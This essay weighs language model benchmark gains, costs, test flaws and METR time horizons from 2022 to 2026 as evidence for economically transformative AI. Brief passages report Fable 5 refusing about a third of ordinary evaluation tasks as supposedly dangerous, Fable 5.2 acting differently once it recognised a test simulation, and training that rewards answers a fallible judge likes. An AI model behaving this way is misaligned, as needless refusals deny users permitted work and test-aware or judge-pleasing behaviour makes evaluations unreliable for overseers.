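# Language model progress since 2022 as evidence for economically transformative AI

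## What economically transformative AI means and what would count as evidence for it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term describes AI by its effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system could therefore be transformative while lacking many human abilities, and a very capable system could fail to be transformative if few people used it. Economists who use the term mostly mean changes in output, productivity and wages.

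Interest in economically transformative AI has grown since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and made language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce language) familiar to the public. These models have improved very fast on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and on longer pieces of work, but measured productivity has risen only modestly. Some observers take the improvement as a sign that a transformation is near, while others take the productivity figures as a sign that it is not. Whether either inference is sound depends on what counts as a transformation, how long such a change takes to appear in productivity figures, and how surprising each fact would be if the other side were right.

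### The definitions

The usual definition goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that now calls itself Coefficient Giving. He meant AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since this left a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which any one of these would satisfy:

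- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology which then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or over half of world wages as of 2016.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main driver of such a transition.

The conditions about scientists and wages concern what AI *could* do, so a system might meet the wage condition on the day it was released, before it had any effect on world output. Karnofsky accepted that neither version strictly implies the other, but thought that anything meeting the detailed version would "quite likely" meet the rough one. Much of the present dispute is about how likely that is.

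Muehlhauser explained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that many readers took the claim to be smaller than intended. The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" typically refers to a much smaller change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the shift after the original Industrial Revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

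Economists who took up the term added speed to its definition. A 2024 draft of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, attributes to Karnofsky the condition that the transition happen over a much shorter period than the historical ones, although his definition has no such condition. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) refers to change with "far greater speed and scope" than the Industrial Revolution, as does a statement by economists reported in Forbes (2026). Speed matters because a change that takes ten years would leave very different traces in the first few years of data than one that takes eighty.

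Other definitions put a number on the change, and one of them relies on the distinction between labour productivity and total factor productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. According to RAND, it can rise because workers become more skilled, because they have more capital per hour worked, or for reasons that neither of these explains. Economists call this remainder total factor productivity and treat it as a rough measure of improvements in technology and organisation, though it also includes any errors in measuring the other factors.

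Total factor productivity growth is the growth of output minus the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of national income. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) calculates it for Britain between 1830 and 1860. Output grew by 2.3% a year. Labour grew by 1.3% a year with a weight of 0.6, which accounts for 0.78 percentage points of output growth. Capital grew by 2.9% a year with a weight of 0.3, which accounts for 0.87 points, and land accounts for about 0.01. The remaining 0.64 points are total factor productivity growth.

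According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025) defines AI as transformative if it raises the growth rate of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used a far higher threshold. He defined explosive growth as gross world product, the output of the whole world, growing by more than 30% a year. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives world output to grow at about 20–30% a year. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30%, it would double every two to three years, according to Davidson's summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021).

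### One future, several verdicts

The same future can meet one of these definitions but not another. Suppose total factor productivity normally grows by about 1% a year and AI raises this to 4% for three decades. Productivity would more than triple, which satisfies the productivity definition and arguably Karnofsky's, but growth would never come near 30%. If the faster growth lasted only three years, productivity would rise by about 12%, which few people would compare with the Industrial Revolution.

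Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* provides a less artificial case. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, well beyond what most economists have projected. That is growth of roughly 6 to 9% a year over four or five years, depending on whether the 32% includes ordinary growth. Such a boom would astonish a government but fall far short of Davidson's standard.

Conversely, output could grow explosively while total factor productivity grows at an unremarkable rate. If machines could stand in for workers almost everywhere, output might double every few years as the economy built more machines, which produce more output, which pays for more machines. Growth accounting would attribute most of that growth to capital, so under a strict productivity definition the change would not count as transformative. This seems to me more a defect of the measure than a real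 doubt about the case, but it is a reason to track output and capital as well as total factor productivity.

### How small the Industrial Revolution looked at first

The most awkward case for any numerical threshold is the Industrial Revolution itself. Crafts gives these growth rates for Britain, in per cent a year:

| Period | Output per worker | Total factor productivity | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
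| 1770–1800 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| 1830–1860 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 2.3 |

The Industrial Revolution, the yardstick for transformative AI, would fail one numerical test outright and might well fail the other. Total output never grew at even a tenth of Davidson's rate. Total factor productivity growth doubled between the first three decades and the last three, which falls short of a factor of three unless the comparison starts from an earlier, lower baseline.

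Muehlhauser addressed this timing problem in a footnote. Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that, within the next few decades, developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, though it did not necessarily expect the impact itself to have happened by then. He compared this to the Industrial Revolution, whose eventual effect may have been "essentially guaranteed by 1810", even though most of it still lay ahead.

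In 1810, the Industrial Revolution was easier to see in Britain's cotton mills than in its national income. Output per worker was only 18.7% higher than in 1770, even though Watt's steam engine and Arkwright's water frame had been introduced in those forty years, and by 1820 the gain over 1770 had slipped to 15.9%. Steam power spread slowly and added almost nothing to output per worker before 1830. Crafts points out that the new technology affected only part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed just 13.4% of workers, while farming and most services carried on much as before.

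Britain's modest economic growth between 1770 and 1820 was more remarkable than it looks. Its population grew by 1.13% a year, and estimates suggest that the pre-industrial economy could sustain a little under 0.5% without wages falling. Crafts estimates that under pre-industrial conditions the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but wages rose by 11.6%. Someone who looked only at the growth rate, without asking what would have happened otherwise, would have missed this. Any attempt to infer AI's effect from a national total faces the same problem.

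The 1810 example is limited as an argument because Muehlhauser wrote only "may have been", even with two centuries of hindsight. Crafts adopts the historian Joel Mokyr's view that the period was exceptional because innovation did not fizzle out as it had before, which nobody in 1810 could have known. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, make practical irreversibility the core of any transformative change, but they apply the test to changes that have already occurred. Calling a change locked in before it arrives is a forecast, and weak statistics can hardly refute it, since its defenders can always reply that the effects have yet to appear, as in 1810. They can fairly say that slow growth does not disprove their view, but they cannot count it as evidence in favour.

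### From a test score to a growth rate

Forecasters who wrote about transformative AI around 2021 had little direct evidence of what AI could do at work, so they relied mostly on computing power. Cotra, whose estimates Davidson quotes as about a 50% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100, asked how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system and when a developer could afford it. Karnofsky had looked for useful trends five years earlier and found little beyond comparisons of computers with the human brain, which he thought had very limited relevance. The language models that followed provided more direct evidence, because people could give them tasks and see what happened.

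A good test score is still several steps from faster economic growth. The system has to manage whole jobs, including the parts that no test covers. Firms have to adopt it and then reorganize their work around it. Large effects on output per hour and economic growth would probably come only after that.

Each step can fail or take a long time. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal include benchmark scores among their indicators, but they see it as part of economists' work to find out how well those scores correspond to economic usefulness. Their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes work on the later steps. In a model by Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, a sudden supply of machine "geniuses" is underused at first because managers have designed most workflows to avoid hard, non-routine problems. Ben Jones finds that even with unlimited machine intelligence, progress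 would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption.

GDP largely leaves out free digital services and improvements in quality, and the economist Diane Coyle, in Arab News' *A world of abundance?*, calls GDP growth at best a lagging indicator of structural change. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson see no contradiction between optimism about a technology and disappointing productivity figures, because they expect both while an economy restructures.

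AI that speeds up science could also raise growth through new technologies, even if most firms never deploy it, which is why Karnofsky gave research its own place in his definition. Automating most existing work does not guarantee a growth explosion if it happens slowly. According to the 2024 draft, machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. Over roughly the last 120 years of that process, income per head in the leading economies grew by about 2% a year.

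### How far an observation should move a belief

The likelihood ratio is a way to weigh evidence of this kind. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by the ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, someone in 2022 gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that AI will transform the economy by 2050. She thinks fast gains on tests are 95% likely if the hypothesis is true. She thinks they are 75% likely if it is false, because developers work hard to raise test scores and because AI could master tests and then stall at any of the later steps. When she sees fast gains, she multiplies her odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.27, which raises her 20% to 24%. The table applies the same arithmetic to other observations, also with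 invented probabilities.

| Observation | Probability if transformation is coming | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gains on tests | 95% | 75% | 1.27 | 24% |
| No fast gains on tests | 5% | 25% | 0.20 | 5% |
| Only modest national productivity growth so far | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 17% |
| A large, widening productivity lead in the sectors that use AI most | 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 56% |

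Stagnant test scores would have been strong evidence against the hypothesis that AI will be economically transformative. Rising scores are only weak evidence for it, because they were likely even if the hypothesis is false. Modest national productivity growth is also weak evidence against it, since Britain's experience in the Industrial Revolution suggests that early growth would be modest whether or not AI proves transformative.

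The weak point of the example is the 75% probability assigned to such gains without a coming transformation. A person who in 2022 put that probability at only 20% should have raised their estimate of a coming transformation from 20% to 54% on seeing the gains. Two people can agree about every score and still disagree about this probability, and much of the argument between enthusiasts and sceptics is about it. The same evidence also shouldn't be counted repeatedly. Ten benchmarks, each with a ratio of 1.27, would raise the estimate from 20% to 73% if they were independent, but they are far from independent when the same few models improve on all of them at once.

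The sector comparison should change the belief most, because it tests the end of the chain and avoids some of the noise in national totals. The Economic Innovation Group (2026) has set up such a test for the United States. For each sector, it multiplies productivity growth by the sector's share of hours worked, subtracts the 2007–19 figure from the 2019–25 figure, and compares the change with the sector's use of AI. Adoption is highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and accommodation and food. Subtracting the earlier period removes long-standing differences between sectors, but not the effects of the pandemic or remote work, which also varied by sector. A slightly larger gain in the sectors that use AI most would also be weak evidence, since an ordinary useful technology would produce one too. For a likelihood ratio near 5, the gap would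 have to be large and keep growing.

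## Test scores since 2022 and the uneven ability behind them

Four benchmarks give an idea of how far language models have come. The best models at first scored below 10% on each, and the newest benchmark dates only from March 2026.

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Its hardest problems, in Tier 4, are at the level of professional research. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from the same foundation, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the goal as well as how to reach it. Humanity's Last Exam contains about 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in a wide range of academic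 subjects.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Midway | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 88% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | below 5% (March 2025) | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
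| Humanity's Last Exam | below 10% (January 2025) | 41.0% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, December 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

Much of this happened in 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on Tier 4 early in the year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, but by September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the test as saturated. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was steadier. The best entry in the 2025 public competition solved 24% of the tasks at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The December figures in the table are developers' own claims, which Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, listed as awaiting independent checks. The November figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

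The launch score for ARC-AGI-3 comes from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the July score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The 79% comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic reported the last Humanity's Last Exam score itself, in *Claude Fable 5.2*. The model could use tools such as web search, so comparing that score with earlier ones somewhat overstates the improvement.

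New benchmarks start with scores near zero partly because test-makers look for tasks that the best models fail, which leaves scores almost no room to fall. The ARC tests are more informative than most in this respect because their designers also required that ordinary people could do them. For every task in ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public with no special training found the solution.

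On ARC-AGI-3, "humans solve 100%" means only that somebody solved each task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, since the scoring penalises wasted moves. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but if the estimate is roughly right, the best models passed the average person some time ago.

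### A common scale

A single test is a poor guide to the rate of progress, since it stops registering improvement once models approach 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by fitting many benchmarks together. Epoch's statistical model gives each AI system an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, and then looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once:

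predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A system whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many systems took overlapping sets of tests, the index can compare GPT-4 with models released three years later, even though hardly any benchmark is useful for both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

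On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126. According to thezvi, Epoch gives Fable 5.2 a score of 173.4, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. The index rose by about 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and by about 23 in the next 15 months. Epoch dates the acceleration to around April 2024. From then until the end of 2025, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier pace.

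The acceleration is reasonably good evidence that progress since 2024 is not limited to a few tests on which models happened to do well. It is only indirect evidence about the economy, because the index leaves out whatever its benchmarks don't measure.

### How reasoning models work

The usual explanation for the faster growth is the introduction of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. The timing fits only loosely, since OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, five months after the breakpoint in Epoch's analysis. However, a breakpoint in a short, noisy series is seldom exact to the month, and other improvements occurred at the same time.

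An ordinary language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of human writing. Developers turn it into a reasoning model by training it further with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, writing out its working each time, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so. After many problems, useful habits such as checking a result or abandoning a hopeless approach become common, although nobody demonstrated them.

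The finished model also uses more computation for each answer, because it writes pages of working before it replies. This improves the answer up to a point. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the evaluation company Vals.ai ran Opus 5 on a set of programming tasks at five levels of reasoning effort. The score rose from 76.7% at the lowest level to 82% and then 89.8% at the next two, but fell to about 88% at the two highest. Vals.ai found that with more effort the model tended to write more complicated programs, which contained more mistakes.

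All of this depends on being able to mark answers quickly and correctly. A program can compare numbers, run code against tests, or check whether a player won a game. Nobody can write a program to decide whether a memo gives sound advice on a merger, or whether a nurse dealt well with a frightened patient. Developers get people or other models to mark such work, but people are slow and disagree with each other, and training against a fallible judge tends to reward answers the judge likes, even when they are bad.

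Benchmarks, like reinforcement learning, need tasks that are easy to mark correctly, so largely the same tasks suit both. Test scores will therefore tend to rise faster than ability at work that is hard to mark. This is one reason to expect fast gains on tests whether or not a transformation is coming, and so one reason to set the figure in the previous section's invented example fairly high, at 75%.

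Fable 5.2 partly supports this. It scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the model carries out scientific work at a computer terminal, compared with 58.7% for Opus 5.5, which came out seven weeks earlier. Thezvi notes that Opus 5.5 kept its lead on some tests where a judge compares finished pieces of work. On one of these, AA-Briefcase, Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 a rating of 1785 and Opus 5.5 a rating of 1800, although Fable 5.2 did better when the same work was marked against a list of criteria. The Remote Labor Index, which tests models on whole freelance projects, is a large exception to the pattern, because Fable 5.2 nearly doubled the older model's result there.

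Ho and Denain (2025) gave a different reason for the gap in an essay for Epoch AI, *The Real Reason AI Benchmarks Haven't Reflected Economic Impacts*. They argued that benchmark designers mostly wanted to compare models with each other rather than measure economic usefulness, so they chose tasks just within reach of the models of the day. For a long time, this ruled out realistic work. If this is right, the gap should narrow as models become good enough to make realistic tests worthwhile.

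That has started to happen. AutomationBench, for example, tests whether a model can carry out multi-step business workflows. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% in November, though thezvi attributes Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 on this test essentially to spending more on each attempt.

### What an answer costs

An economist needs to know a system's price as well as its test score, because a firm will not use a system that does the work well but costs more than an employee. Price has become a practical concern because models now use long chains of reasoning. When Fable 5 came out, it scored 5.7% higher than Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Running the full set of tests cost $9,940 for Fable 5 and $4,970 for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

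Fable 5.2 now leads the same index, and at its highest setting it is the most expensive of the 73 models in the cost ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. The model produced 275 million tokens across the whole index, against a median of 72.8 million. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted.

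The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which gathered past and present prices for running benchmarks. If that continued, the $26.54 task would cost between $2.65 and $5.31 a year later. The price of useful work has probably fallen less, because cheap models may match an older model's score on a benchmark without matching it at everything else.

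Recent releases fit the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost, and beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. The comparison with Fable is less straightforward because OpenAI ran its own model at its second-highest effort setting and compared it with Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Astra's score also covered 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113.

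More reasoning can save money. ARC Prize spent $26,098 to run GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up at maximum reasoning effort. With reasoning turned off, the run cost $49,791 and the model scored much worse.

The system with the best score is usually too expensive for routine work, and the same score becomes affordable a year or two later. A record score will therefore probably have few economic effects in the months after it is set, even if the ability is real.

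### Faults in the tests

Once a test's questions are public, they are likely to end up in later models' training data, and a model may then reproduce an answer instead of working it out. This is called contamination, and the usual defence is to keep some of the questions private. But a developer can still train a model on close imitations of the questions.

The jump on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 raised this suspicion. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8%, and ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that Anthropic developed the model after the games' format became public, so the company could have prepared it with similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 did no better than Fable 5 or the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller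 than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

One person's private test can't establish what Anthropic did, and Ning doesn't claim that it can. Practice is also legitimate from an economic point of view, because a model that has practised on thousands of invoices is better at handling them. But ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure how well a system copes with the unfamiliar, so practice makes the score overstate that ability.

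Wrong answer keys, by contrast, make scores too low. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects, each with automatic tests that decide whether a solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a flawless programmer would have scored about 84% if all the other problems were sound.

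In December 2025 the leading models had scored between 76% and 81%. Scores may have seemed to level off mostly because they were near the highest score the test allowed. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflated their scores even as the test's ceiling held them down.

Epoch also released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The table above therefore compares a score on the original Tier 4 with a score on the corrected one. This can't account for much of the rise. Even if half the original reference answers had been wrong, a model that scored 10% would have deserved only about 20%.

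OpenAI commissioned much of FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems, which may have helped its models' scores. This is less of a concern because Anthropic's Fable 5 had already reached 88% before GPT-6 Astra came out.

Safety measures also make test scores harder to interpret. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks when evaluators ran it on Agents' Last Exam. It classed science questions as dangerous biology or cybersecurity, and an older model, Opus 4.8, took over in the middle of the task, so the score reflected the work of both models.

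Finally, the tests behind the scores change. The Decoder reported a score of 64.9 for Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at its release, when the index combined ten tests. By late July the index combined nine tests, and Fable 5 scored 60. A score of 65 for Fable 5.2 in November therefore does not mean that Anthropic made no progress between June and November.

None of these faults is large enough to explain a rise from 5% to 98%, or a rise on four different tests at once. But because of them, we can learn very little from differences of a few points between rival models.

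### Uneven ability

Language models have uneven, or "jagged", ability. They are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find no harder. A person who can solve research problems in mathematics can almost certainly learn to order stock for a vending machine, but we can't infer the same of a language model. The word "jagged" caught on after an experiment with management consultants. According to thezvi, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

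Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, is a simulation in which a model runs a small vending business. Fable 5.2 did badly at it. It paid 40% more for its goods, negotiated worse and had trouble with memory. It did badly partly because it recognised the simulation and suspected that suppliers' failures and customers' complaints were traps, so it took few risks. How it would run a real vending machine is unknown.

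A list of scores is not enough to establish that ability is uneven. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives the following for GPT-6 Astra:

- 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in the more favourable of two set-ups
- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer
- 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam
- 41.4% on AutomationBench

The wide spread in scores may only mean that AutomationBench is the hardest of the four tests, in which case a competent person's scores would vary in a similar way. Showing that the system's ability is uneven requires comparing it with people on each kind of task.

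*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) tries to do this systematically. It tests ten broad abilities drawn from a long-established theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total, and 100% corresponds to a well-educated adult.

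GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. According to the paper, the total can mislead because a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would behave like a person with amnesia.

A theory of how abilities vary among people may not be the right way to classify a machine's abilities. The equal weights are also a convention, unrelated to what employers pay for. Still, a profile is much more useful than a total for judging which jobs a system could do, because it shows which abilities the system lacks.

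GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 again show how much a lack of memory can matter. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every developer. In that set-up, a model loses its private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it chose to write down. A second set-up preserves the reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off, as OpenAI's own products do. Astra scored 99.9% in this set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

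Even with reasoning effort turned off, it scored 96.7% in the second set-up, 34 points more than at full effort in the first. In July OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same two changes raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize prefers the standard set-up for comparing models and believes that a truly general system should be able to handle it. But an employer would use the model with its memory switched on, so the higher score seems more relevant for economic purposes.

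The comparison that spread at Astra's launch, 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different set-ups. The Next Web published the comparison and later pointed out the problem in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize's own results table lists 30.16% for Opus 5 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2 in the same ARC-AGI-3 column, although the first comes from the standard set-up and the second matches the figure thezvi gives for the favourable one. Under the standard set-up, scores rose from 30% in July to 79% in November.

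ARC Prize does not regard even a score of 99.9% as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work lacks.

### A job with ten parts

Suppose a job has ten necessary parts and an AI system gets each one right 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes the whole job about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% for each part, it completes the job about 90% of the time. If it gets one part right only 5% of the time, it can't complete the job more than 5% of the time, however good it is at the other nine.

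| Success on each part | Average of the ten | Whole job |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 35% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 5% | 81.5% | 2% |
| Nine at 99%, one at 5% | 89.6% | 5% |
| Nine at 99%, one at 95% | 98.6% | 87% |
| All ten at 99% | 99% | 90% |

Averages therefore overstate how ready a system is to take over a job. The systems in the first and third rows have almost the same average, and would score about the same on a benchmark that gave equal credit for each part, even though one finishes about a third of its jobs and the other about one in twenty.

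Fable 5.2 scores 89% on OSWorld 2.1 with partial credit, but 55% when only fully completed tasks count, according to thezvi. Anthropic put the partial-credit figure in its table. For comparison, a model with an 89% chance of success on each of five independent steps would complete all five about 56% of the time.

Large gains can also come late and suddenly. Between the second and third rows, nine abilities improve a great deal, but the job's success rate barely changes. Between the third and fourth, only one ability improves, which raises the average by nine points and the success rate from 5% to 87%. Someone who tracked only completed jobs would have seen years of failure and then sudden success. The jump in Astra's score once it could keep its reasoning is a small example of this, since the model itself had not changed.

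Scores are especially prone to such jumps on work that has to be right in every detail. thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scores 7.2% and GPT-6 Astra 8.6% on the Legal Agent Benchmark. A system can score this low while meeting most requirements. If a legal assignment had 50 independent requirements and missing any one meant failure, a system that met each of them 95% of the time would pass only 8% of the time. At 99%, it would pass 61% of the time. Eight days after Fable 5.2 appeared, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra had more than double Fable 5.2's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that also demands that every requirement be met.

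It is a strong assumption that the parts fail independently. If all the failures fall on the same difficult jobs, a system that succeeds at each of ten parts 90% of the time could finish up to 90% of jobs. If each failure falls on a different job, it could finish none. The cap holds even without independence, because no system can finish a job more often than it succeeds at the hardest necessary part.

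The calculation also leaves out the chance to notice a mistake and try again. If a system could reliably detect its failures and make one more independent attempt at each failed part, its success rate would rise from 90% to 99% on each part and from 35% to 90% on the whole job. Programmers can often detect failures by running tests, but errors accumulate in work where results are hard to check.

Suppose an AI succeeds 99% of the time on each of nine parts of a job, but only 5% of the time on the tenth. If a person does the tenth part and always gets it right, 91% of the jobs come out correctly. An uneven system can therefore be very useful long before it can replace anyone. But somebody has to know which part is the weak one, and that is hard to guess from how difficult the part would be for a person. Somebody also has to catch the 9% of jobs that go wrong, and the time this takes reduces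 the saving.

The person's possible gain depends on how much of the time the weak part used to take. If it took a tenth, one person can handle at most ten times as many jobs. If it took half, the limit is twice as many, even if the AI does its share instantly and for free. Further progress on the parts the AI already does well barely moves this limit, but a system that learned to do the weak part would remove it. Growth models apply the same reasoning about weak links to a whole economy.

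## Measurements of how long a task AI can complete

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time is a more familiar unit than a benchmark score, from which an employer can't tell how much work a system could take over. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure, and its chart of time horizons has become one of the best-known pieces of evidence about where AI is heading.

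### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to 30 hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data files from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

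METR first paid skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that lacked such times. Each model then attempted every task about eight times, with tools for writing and running code, and a program scored each attempt as a success or failure.

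Finally, METR fitted a curve for each model, relating the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 would have an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same form of curve, but it estimates a task's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR bases it on how long people take.

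A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A series of separate short tasks also doesn't count as one long task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

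### From four minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Most of these rounded values come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Progress was faster than at least one close observer expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made when Opus 4.5 held the record. The forecast was that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of it being below 15 hours. Mythos Preview had passed 15 hours by May.

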